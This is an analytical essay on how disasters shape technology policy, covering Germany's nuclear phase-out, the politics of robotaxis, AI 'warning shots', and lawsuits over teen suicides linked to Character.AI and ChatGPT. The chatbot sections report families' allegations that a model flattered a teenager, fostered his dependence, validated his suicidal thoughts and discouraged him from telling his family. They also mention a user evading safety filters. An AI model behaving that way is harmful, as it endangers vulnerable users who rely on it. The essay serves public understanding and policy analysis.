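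Germany already had a policy to return to, a 2002 law intended to close every nuclear plant by about 2022. In 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years, and the protest movement revived. Campaigners had planned a human chain against nuclear power before the Japanese earthquake. The day after the earthquake, about 60,000 people formed a 27-mile chain in a state where Merkel's party faced a difficult election two weeks later.

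After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in March 2011, German Chancellor Angela Merkel first said that German plants faced no such earthquake or tsunami. Within days she ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut, initially for three months. An ethics commission then considered whether the risks of nuclear power were acceptable at all, and recommended phasing it out. Parliament approved the phase-out by 513 votes to 79 on June 30, less than four months after the disaster and a year before Japan's parliamentary inquiry reported on its causes.

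Germany also had something to replace the reactors with. Renewables had grown from 10 to 20 percent of its electricity between 2005 and 2011, and the companies that built them wanted the market. Nuclear power supplied under a quarter of German electricity, compared with about three-quarters in France. Italy had even less to replace when it closed its plants after Chernobyl. Most cities are in a similar position with robotaxis. Few residents depend on them yet, so a ban would be politically easy now and harder in ten years.

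The effect of trust in regulators is harder to judge. After Chernobyl, many French people accused officials of playing down the fallout, and some set up their own radiation laboratory. France still kept its reactors, so distrust of officials was not enough to end nuclear power there. Hoffman and Durlak did not measure trust in each country's regulator before Fukushima, so it may have mattered more than their comparison can show.

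Studies of more countries support the emphasis on organisation and allies. Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, followed 12 democracies for two years. They offer two hypotheses for others to test. The first is that an accident is more likely to change policy when protest is intense, matches public opinion and has major political allies. The second is that such protest is more likely where campaigners already have an organisation and an ongoing debate to join. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* concludes that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to produce antinuclear policy.

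A comparison of a few countries provides limited evidence. Hoffman and Durlak chose Germany partly because it reacted differently, and it is easy to find something distinctive in Germany's past once we know how it reacted. They also say that long-standing cultural ties between Germany and Japan made the disaster feel close, which is much harder to test than whether the 2002 law existed.

Germany's nuclear phase-out was a blanket ban, since it closed plants that did not share Fukushima's flaw. Such a ban can still be rational, because a country can decide that it doesn't want to live with a technology's worst possible accident, however well engineers manage the risk. But that is a different decision from correcting the cause of a disaster, and legislators should say which one they are making.

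### The sides over robotaxis

Arguments over robotaxis in the United States do not yet follow party lines closely. Robotaxis operate in Phoenix and Austin, in states with Republican legislatures, and in San Francisco, in a state with a Democratic one. In 2025, the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to speed the deployment of self-driving cars, while Josh Hawley, also a Republican senator, argued that only humans should drive cars and trucks. A Pew survey in late 2021 found Republicans more likely than Democrats to call driverless cars a bad idea for society, but the parties in Congress have not adopted opposing programmes on the issue.

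Jobs divide people more clearly. The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, backed a 2023 California bill to require a trained human in every heavy self-driving truck. Nearly all legislators of both parties supported the bill, which passed the Assembly 69 to 4 and the Senate 36 to 2, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, sided with the companies and vetoed it. The Teamsters have also supported a proposal in Boston to require a human safety operator in driverless cars. A fatal crash would strengthen the union's case for these requirements, which it already makes on other grounds.

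Disabled people have reasons to take either side when a death leads to calls for a ban on self-driving cars. The National Federation of the Blind has long supported the cars, which could let blind people travel without depending on a driver. Some drivers refuse passengers with guide dogs, and the US Justice Department sued Uber over such refusals in 2025. But many wheelchair users can't board an ordinary robotaxi. A ban would make some disabled people less independent but would change little for those who already couldn't use the service.

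Cities often want more control over driverless cars than the law gives them. In August 2023, California's utilities regulator let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of the city's transport and fire officials. Operators generally prefer state or national rules to separate rules for each city. A city with no power over permits can still hold hearings, release emergency-service records and sue, so a death can turn an old dispute about who should regulate the cars into a public campaign.

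A few people have attacked self-driving cars. In Chandler, Arizona, residents slashed tyres and threw rocks at Waymo's test vehicles, and in August 2018 a man pointed a revolver at one with a safety driver inside. He told police that he despised the cars and referred to Herzberg's death. This was an extreme case of spillover, since her death had involved a different company. Later attacks had less to do with safety. A crowd burned a Waymo during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco in 2024, and protesters against immigration raids burned several in Los Angeles in June 2025. Attacks like these show that the cars are convenient targets, but they are very weak evidence of what most residents think.

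### Distrust of AI companies and support for bans

Opinion on regulating AI in general is not sharply partisan either. In 2025, Pew found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI. The same year, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Bracy (2026) notes in *AI risks are here* that the Trump administration, after trying to curb AI regulation, issued an order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced systems.

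*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine what predicts support for restrictions on AI. The survey asked about slowing AI development and banning certain advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans. Conservatives were slightly more likely to support bans, but political orientation made no difference to support for slowing development.

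Trust in AI companies mattered more. The measure combined trust in the companies with beliefs that developers put safety above profit and can control their systems. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation (SD, a typical distance from the average) higher, support for slowing AI was 0.27 SD lower, or about 0.4 of a point on a seven-point scale, and support for bans was 0.11 SD lower, or about 0.2 of a point.

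Perceived risk was a much stronger predictor of support for bans. When Bullock and colleagues added it to the analysis, each SD of perceived risk was associated with 0.59 SD more support, or nearly a full point, and the link between distrust of companies and support for bans disappeared. Distrust still predicted support for slowing AI. If these links are causal, a company that conceals a fatal fault would mainly increase demands for slower development, and support for a ban would not grow much unless people felt endangered. But one survey can't establish causation, because people who already want a ban may rate the risk higher and trust the companies less. The survey also didn't ask about cars.

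After adjustment for other attitudes, people with higher scores for trust in government were more supportive of both kinds of restriction. Two of the three questions used to measure that trust asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the scores partly reflect confidence that rules would work. When asked simply whether they trusted governments, people who reported more trust tended to want fewer restrictions, though this result was not adjusted for their other views.

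AI regulation can divide people politically, even if it hasn't yet clearly done so in the United States. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the proposed European rules were adequate.

For now, the American dispute over robotaxis is mostly about work, access and local control. It could still become polarized, since people can be as loyal to a union or a city as to a party. Party leaders can also change position quickly when an accident happens shortly before an election, as one did in Sweden.

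### Disasters as warning shots

Some people who worry about far more dangerous AI hope for a "warning shot", a limited disaster that persuades governments to act before a larger one. They argue that catastrophic risks from AI sound speculative and officials rarely restrict a profitable technology because of a forecast, but that a real disaster would make the danger concrete. After Chernobyl, governments agreed two international conventions within five months, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them.

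The hope is reasonable, but Chernobyl was an unusually favourable case. Radiation detectors in Sweden exposed the accident within two days, so nobody could seriously dispute that it had happened or where. The accident affected many countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the necessary experts and lawyers and counted the Soviet Union as a member. Fukushima received the same top severity rating but led only to a voluntary international action plan. Even the 1986 conventions covered only warning and assistance, and left reactor design and operation to each country.

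A fatal incident serves as a warning only if people understand what caused it. Suppose the software that controls drug pumps in several hospitals begins giving fatal doses. The first hospital blames a power cut and the second a faulty update, while lawyers at a third advise everyone to say nothing. By the time investigators trace the deaths to one AI system, most people have heard another explanation and lost interest. Those who already suspected the software may feel vindicated, but few others will change their minds.

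Near misses are even easier to misread. If an AI system tries to do something dangerous and fails, engineers may disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or proof that the safeguards work. People can also get used to a series of small failures, each only slightly worse than the last. Waiting for a warning shot is partly circular, because an event counts as one only if it persuades people, and nobody has agreed beforehand what would persuade them.

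Attribution is difficult when AI is one cause among several. Investigators might never establish, for example, whether AI helped somebody design a virus. At a June 2026 panel reported by Bracy, Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute said that causation is hard to prove even for harm to children, and that action on social media had needed whistleblowers and internal studies. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University expected more incidents involving children to lead to more regulation, because society has little tolerance for harm to them. Both can be right, so governments may act most readily on harms whose cause is hard to prove.

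A disaster might also come too late, when AI systems are already too widespread or too capable for the obvious remedy to work, or it might be so severe that governments have no attention left for prevention. Simon MacDougall, who introduced the Dublin panel, observed that the biggest event doesn't always produce the new rules, because timing, public pressure and media reaction also matter.

Finally, governments may respond to the wrong thing. After a major AI-assisted cyberattack, they might buy more AI for defence and do nothing about how companies release powerful models. That might be sensible, but it isn't the restraint that advocates of the warning-shot theory expect. Governments can also adopt a draft written for another purpose, as happened with old surveillance proposals after September 11.

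Engineers can learn from a disaster whatever politicians do. With a detailed record of the failure, they can reproduce it and test a remedy, which is how accident investigation has made flying safer. The case that engineers can learn from accidents is stronger than the case that accidents will create political will. Engineers need the evidence preserved to do this work, but the chance to learn from deaths is no reason to wait for them before acting on known risks.

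### What to prepare before a death

The main practical difficulty is that public attention fades before investigators finish. The NTSB's final report on Herzberg's death took 20 months, but its preliminary report appeared after about two and mentioned the disabled emergency braking. A legislature can plan around both reports. It could require investigators to publish the established facts within 60 days, allow only temporary measures until then, and commit to a hearing when the final report comes out. The hearing would give the findings a second chance to influence the law after the news coverage has ended.

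Suppose a state is about to license Larkway, the imaginary robotaxi company, and wants to agree in advance on what will trigger an official response. Its law could require an outside inquiry after any death with the automated system driving, whoever seems to be at fault. It could also require a review of every operator using similar equipment after a second incident with the same apparent cause. Emergency restrictions should expire on a date set by the law unless the regulator renews them and gives reasons. Officials can't foresee every failure, so they need some freedom to act outside these triggers, but they should have to explain publicly why they did.

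Independent investigators need legal authority to copy the car's recordings, preserve the exact version of the software that was running and interview remote staff before memories fade. Otherwise a family may have to fight for years to get the data, as the plaintiffs did in Benavides v. Tesla. The state should settle the rules on trade secrets and have specialists under contract in advance, and it can rehearse with a crash in which nobody was badly hurt. AI systems outside transport often have no equivalent of the NTSB, so legislators would first have to decide who investigates.

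Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest policy proposals as thoroughly thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. California could bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026 without stopping its city service only because it had adopted rules for partial restrictions that April. A state could draft similar limits in advance for darkness, heavy rain, school zones and faulty remote assistance, each with a test for lifting it.

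Publishing the drafts early would let unions, disabled passengers, cities and operators find defects in them while nobody is grieving or under attack. It would also make lobbying easier to see. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, and recommends that safety advocates build their own long-term relationships with the staff who draft bills. Before attaching a draft to a particular death, legislators should ask whether it would have made that death less likely, whoever wrote it. If it wouldn't, the measure may still be worth passing, but it needs a different justification.

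**Cross-party sponsors.** Legislators from opposing parties will find it easier to agree on triggers before the next death, while none of them knows which company, city or governor it will embarrass. A measure that both parties support can still be poorly aimed. California's truck bill had overwhelming support in both parties, and it would have required a human in every heavy truck, whatever the company's safety record. But broad support helps a measure survive a change of government. Germany's governing parties and most of the opposition voted for the 2011 nuclear phase-out, and the last reactors closed in April 2023 under a chancellor from a different party, only a few months late despite a shortage of Russian gas.

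## Applying the steps to deaths linked to chatbots

After a fatal car crash, it is clear that the collision killed the victim, and an agency can send investigators to find out why it happened. When someone dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, there is no agreed test for whether the chatbot caused the death and no equivalent agency to investigate. The deaths of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, show which of the steps still work without either.

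### What the families allege and the companies answer

Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024. He had been talking to a character on Character.AI, a service whose users chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that Character.AI offered children a product designed to make them dependent, that one of its characters drew her son into an intimate relationship, and that the service did not get him help when he wrote about suicide.

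Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its characters wrote, but the judge rejected that defence at an early stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled several suits over harm to teenagers. Garcia's was among those it agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

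Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in Orange County, California, died on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), says they allege that the model GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also accuse OpenAI of releasing the model despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

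OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

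In January 2026, a San Francisco judge combined 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported. The Raines had opposed the move. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

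### Why a conversation is harder to judge than a crash

An investigator can classify a car crash by asking whether the victim would have lived if the system had worked properly and nothing else had changed. For a chatbot, people disagree about what working properly means. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious distress. They agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

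Volvo could simulate 20 variations of Elaine Herzberg's walk across the road because her path did not depend on the car's software. But in a conversation, each message depends on the last reply, so changing one reply can also change what the user does next. If ChatGPT had refused to go on when Adam first mentioned suicide, he might have told his parents, opened a different chatbot, or stopped telling anyone. His earlier suicidal thoughts suggest that he was already at risk, but they don't show that the conversations made no difference, because a bad reply may do the most harm to someone who is already vulnerable.

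California negligence law uses a looser test. A jury asks whether the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which allows for several causes. But judges have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between someone else's negligence and the death, and the exceptions are narrow. The Raines will probably have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger.

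Both sides take their figures from the same conversations. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. A reply that urges someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions probably come from the referrals OpenAI cites in its defence. The totals don't show the important difference between a referral that ended the discussion and one that ChatGPT followed with an answer to the question.

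Counting suicides among users would not show a chatbot's effect on the suicide rate either. In October 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. If they died by suicide at roughly the world rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 would die each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. This is only a rough estimate, because its users aren't representative of the world's population. If a chatbot changed that rate by one percent, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year. A few lawsuits can reveal what a chatbot wrote to particular people, but they can't show whether it raises or lowers the rate among all users.

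Investigators could get better evidence by giving the same version of the model the same conversation up to a crucial message, then generating its reply several hundred times. Because chatbots' replies vary, this would show whether a harmful reply was a fluke or the model's usual behaviour. Psychologists could also interview the person's relatives and friends and study medical records, a method called psychological autopsy, to learn what else was happening in the person's life. Neither method would prove what the person would have done otherwise, but together they could rule out some explanations.

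Researchers can also test chatbots before anyone dies. Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his co-authors asked clinicians to rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put the questions to three chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that all three regularly refused the six riskiest questions, but their answers varied on slightly more indirect ones. A test like this is easy to repeat after every software update, but it uses only single questions, while the families describe relationships that lasted months.

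### Who has seen the conversations

A chatbot's maker has less power than a carmaker to hide the most basic record of what happened, because anyone who can open the user's account can read what the chatbot wrote. The Raines found their son's conversations on his phone, while the plaintiffs in Benavides v. Tesla needed a hacker to recover what the car had recorded. But a chatbot account doesn't show how the company's systems scored each message, whether an employee ever saw one, or what testers had found before the model's release. Those records are more like a car's software logs, and families usually have to go to court to get them.

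OpenAI gave the court Adam's transcripts under seal and quoted little from them in public. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that his parents' complaint had used selective passages that needed more context. A December update added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Privacy was a decent reason for caution at first, but a weak one once his parents wanted more of the record public.

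Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society put that at 1.2 million people. No incident-reporting law then in force required OpenAI to publish the estimate, which gave the public some idea of the scale of the problem.

OpenAI acknowledges that the estimate depends on how well software can detect something rare. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of the users who show these signs and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 150 would show the signs and the detector would flag 135 of them, but it would also flag about 1,000 users without the signs. Only 12 percent of the flags would be correct. A small change in the rate of false flags would greatly change any count based on them.

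OpenAI also reported progress. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. Clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. But OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and ran the automated grading. While outsiders can check Waymo's crash figures against police reports, they have no comparable public record of what ChatGPT tells people in despair.

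OpenAI has been more willing to admit a specific omission than to accept that it caused a death. According to Edelson, after a shooting by someone who had used ChatGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not alerted the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly. OpenAI could confirm that omission from its own records.

### Courts, states and the FTC in place of a safety board

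No American agency investigates a chatbot death as the NTSB investigates a crash. Lawsuits do some of this investigating, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Coordinating the California cases lets the families share that material and lets one judge decide questions common to the cases. But a suit serves the family that brings it, and it can end in a private settlement before anyone establishes what happened, as Garcia's did.

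State attorneys general can continue legal action after the families settle. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot when it sued the maker of Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, saying it made unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

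Under this approach, a state can prove that a company misled parents without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. A victory would therefore establish something about OpenAI's integrity but leave open what part ChatGPT played in Adam's death. The nine states are also suing in separate courts, which could disagree.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how chatbots affect children. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to answer questions but did not accuse them of breaking the law, so it can compare their practices before deciding which companies to act against. Such studies are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A chatbot company would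 replace its models many times in that period.

### Sorting the new limits and laws

Neither company had an emergency halt like the one Uber ordered the day after Herzberg's death. The public learned of the deaths from lawsuits filed eight months after Setzer died and four months after Raine died, and the measures that followed were meant to last.

| Measure | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's under-18 limit, November 2025 | Ends open-ended chat for minors but keeps other features | Calibrated reform |
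| OpenAI's parental controls and age checks, from September 2025 | Give teenagers stricter safeguards and can alert parents | Calibrated reform |
| California's SB 243, January 2026 | Requires a suicide-prevention protocol and reminders that a chatbot is not human | Calibrated reform |
| California's AB 1064, vetoed in October 2025 | Would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless they met a strict safety test | Close to a ban for minors |
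| GUARD Act, introduced in the US Senate in October 2025 | Would bar AI companions for minors | Ban for minors |

Character.AI first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then ended open-ended chats for them in late November. The company said it was responding partly to questions from regulators (Fortune, 2025). The restriction applied only to one company and to the feature that the families blamed, though it looks like a ban to a 15-year-old. If Character.AI had known that Setzer was 14, ending open-ended chats for minors would have prevented the conversations at the centre of his mother's suit.

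People on the same side of the litigation judged Character.AI's age limit differently. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, praised the company for taking responsibility in a way he had not seen in 30 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Garcia told reporters she did not think the company had acted "just because they're good corporate citizens", according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*. The Kentucky Attorney General objected that the limit removed only open-ended chat and left minors with access to other harmful features, such as interactive stories.

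OpenAI published a 120-day safety plan a week after the Raines sued. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company promised more protection for teenagers and began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently. OpenAI added parental controls later that September and software that estimates users' ages in January. In August 2026, it launched a separate version for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company automatically places users it estimates to be under 18 in this version. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive warnings in some high-risk situations.

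These changes fit the allegations in the Raine case fairly well. OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of messages in Adam's conversations, and a warning to his parents might have given them a chance to step in. But a parent has to know that the child uses ChatGPT and link the accounts, and the software has to estimate the child's age correctly. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that the protections are not a guarantee. Some teenagers may also stop confiding in anyone if they expect their parents to be alerted.

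SB 243 makes some of these practices law. Operators of companion chatbots must publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service such as 988, which anyone in the United States can call or text. If they know a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. The bill's author introduced it in January 2025, so a draft already existed when the Raines' lawsuit drew attention to the problem.

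From July 2027, companies must also report to California each year how many crisis referrals they made. The count will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in danger or if the software gets better at noticing them. OpenAI also counted more than 100 referrals in a case that ended in a death.

The same uncertainty is an argument for banning AI companions for minors. If clinicians can't agree on a good reply and outsiders can't check the companies' tests, nobody can tell which products are safe for a 14-year-old. Children also can't judge the risk, and the law already sets age limits on driving and alcohol. But some isolated teenagers may have nobody else to talk to, and determined ones could get around a ban by lying about their age or using a general chatbot as a companion. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he warned that the bill could unintentionally stop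 minors from using such tools at all.

On present evidence, it is reasonable to keep minors away from products sold as romantic or emotional companions, because the possible harm is severe and those products offer little that a child needs. This reasoning doesn't extend to every chatbot a teenager uses for homework. An age limit also doesn't protect adults, and several of the people who died in the coordinated cases were adults. In February 2026, OpenAI promised a feature that would let adults choose someone to receive a warning if they seemed to need support (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026).

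So far the dispute over children and chatbots has not followed party lines. A Republican and a Democrat introduced the GUARD Act together. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general asked more than a dozen technology companies for stronger safeguards. The letter was also a case of spillover, since most of the companies had no part in either death. The spillover was fair to the extent that their chatbots also tend to agree with users.

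### What happened to trust

No pollster seems to have asked parents or users the same questions about chatbots before and after these deaths became public. Existing surveys can show how people felt at one moment, but not how far their trust fell.

In April and May 2025, after Garcia's suit but before the Raines', the nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers. Nearly three-quarters had used an AI companion at least once, and half said they did not trust the information or advice it gave. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers and their parents that autumn, about a month after the Raines sued. Among the teenagers, 59 percent used ChatGPT, 9 percent used Character.AI, and about 12 percent had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Fifty-eight percent of the parents were not comfortable with a child seeking that kind of help from a chatbot.

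Some parents also didn't know that their teenagers used chatbots. Only 51 percent of parents thought their teenager did, while 64 percent of teenagers said they did. Parents can't withdraw permission for something they don't know about, so teenagers' chatbot use is a poor measure of how much their parents trust the companies.

The death could have reduced trust in ChatGPT even though its weekly users grew from about 800 million in October 2025 to more than 900 million by February 2026. Many people use ChatGPT for work or recipes, and someone can rely on it for those and still not want a child to confide in it. OpenAI's totals would also barely change if every user in distress stopped using it.

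### Why Character.AI failed

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, but the deaths linked to its chatbots do not seem to be the only cause. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But the company said in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

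Earlier figures support that account. According to *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*, the company expected $50 million in annual revenue from 20 million monthly users, or $2.50 per user, while spending millions of dollars a month to operate. The company's founders had already left for Google.

The limit on minors probably hurt, but it is unlikely to explain the failure, because most users could still chat. Fewer than 10 percent of users gave their age as under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. The true share may have been higher, since children lie about their age, and the youngest users may also have been the keenest.

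OpenAI is a rough comparison. It faces more lawsuits over deaths than Character.AI did but has kept growing, and it has far more money and many uses besides companionship. The lawsuits against Character.AI therefore seem to have hastened the end of a weak business. They drained its cash and must have made it harder to attract new investors. GM similarly closed Cruise, which was expensive to run and had lost its permits after a crash.

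Smirks and Pangs, a buyer backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction in early December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid at over $32 million. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), $24.7 million of that was cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. The families' claims probably explain little of that drop, because a buyer in a bankruptcy sale can usually take the assets without the old debts.

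The sale led to a new dispute about trust, over users' conversations. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block it, saying that the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a draft contract left out all nine privacy conditions the states had asked for. Character.AI says that the buyer will keep running the service and that no under-18 accounts or data will be transferred, but that promise covers only users it has identified as minors. A bankruptcy judge was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

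### Which lessons carry over from cars

The advice to preserve evidence applies almost unchanged to chatbot deaths. A company that learns of a death should keep the conversation, the exact version of the model and the record of every automated warning, because it may retire the model within months. If the company goes bankrupt, a buyer interested in the product has little reason to look after evidence about a death, a danger that the car cases lacked. A court approving the sale could order the company to preserve that evidence separately, with access only for investigators and the families.

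The idea of a human supervisor does not apply to chatbots. Tesla can argue that a driver agreed to watch the road. OpenAI's argument that Adam broke its rules and evaded its safeguards is similar, but he never agreed to supervise ChatGPT. The safeguards existed to protect people in his condition, so a company should expect some of them to try to get around those safeguards. His evasion may still matter to a jury deciding how much OpenAI could have prevented.

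Regulators also can't use two of their most useful tools for robotaxis on chatbots. They can keep a robotaxi off freeways, but they can't confine a chatbot to safe topics in the same way, because a dangerous conversation can begin with a question about homework. Nor can they compare a chatbot with a human baseline, as they do with robotaxi crashes per mile, because nobody records how often friends, teachers or search engines make a suicidal person's situation worse.

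Testing whether a fix works is easier in one respect, because fatal crashes are rare, while OpenAI's estimate implies more than a million conversations a week that could test its safeguards. By the rule of three, a random sample of 300 conversations without a harmful reply would suggest a failure rate below 1 percent, but a 1 percent rate would still affect 12,000 of 1.2 million people each week. To be confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, or 120 people a week, the clinicians would have to read 30,000 conversations without finding a harmful reply, and they would first have to agree on what counts as harmful.
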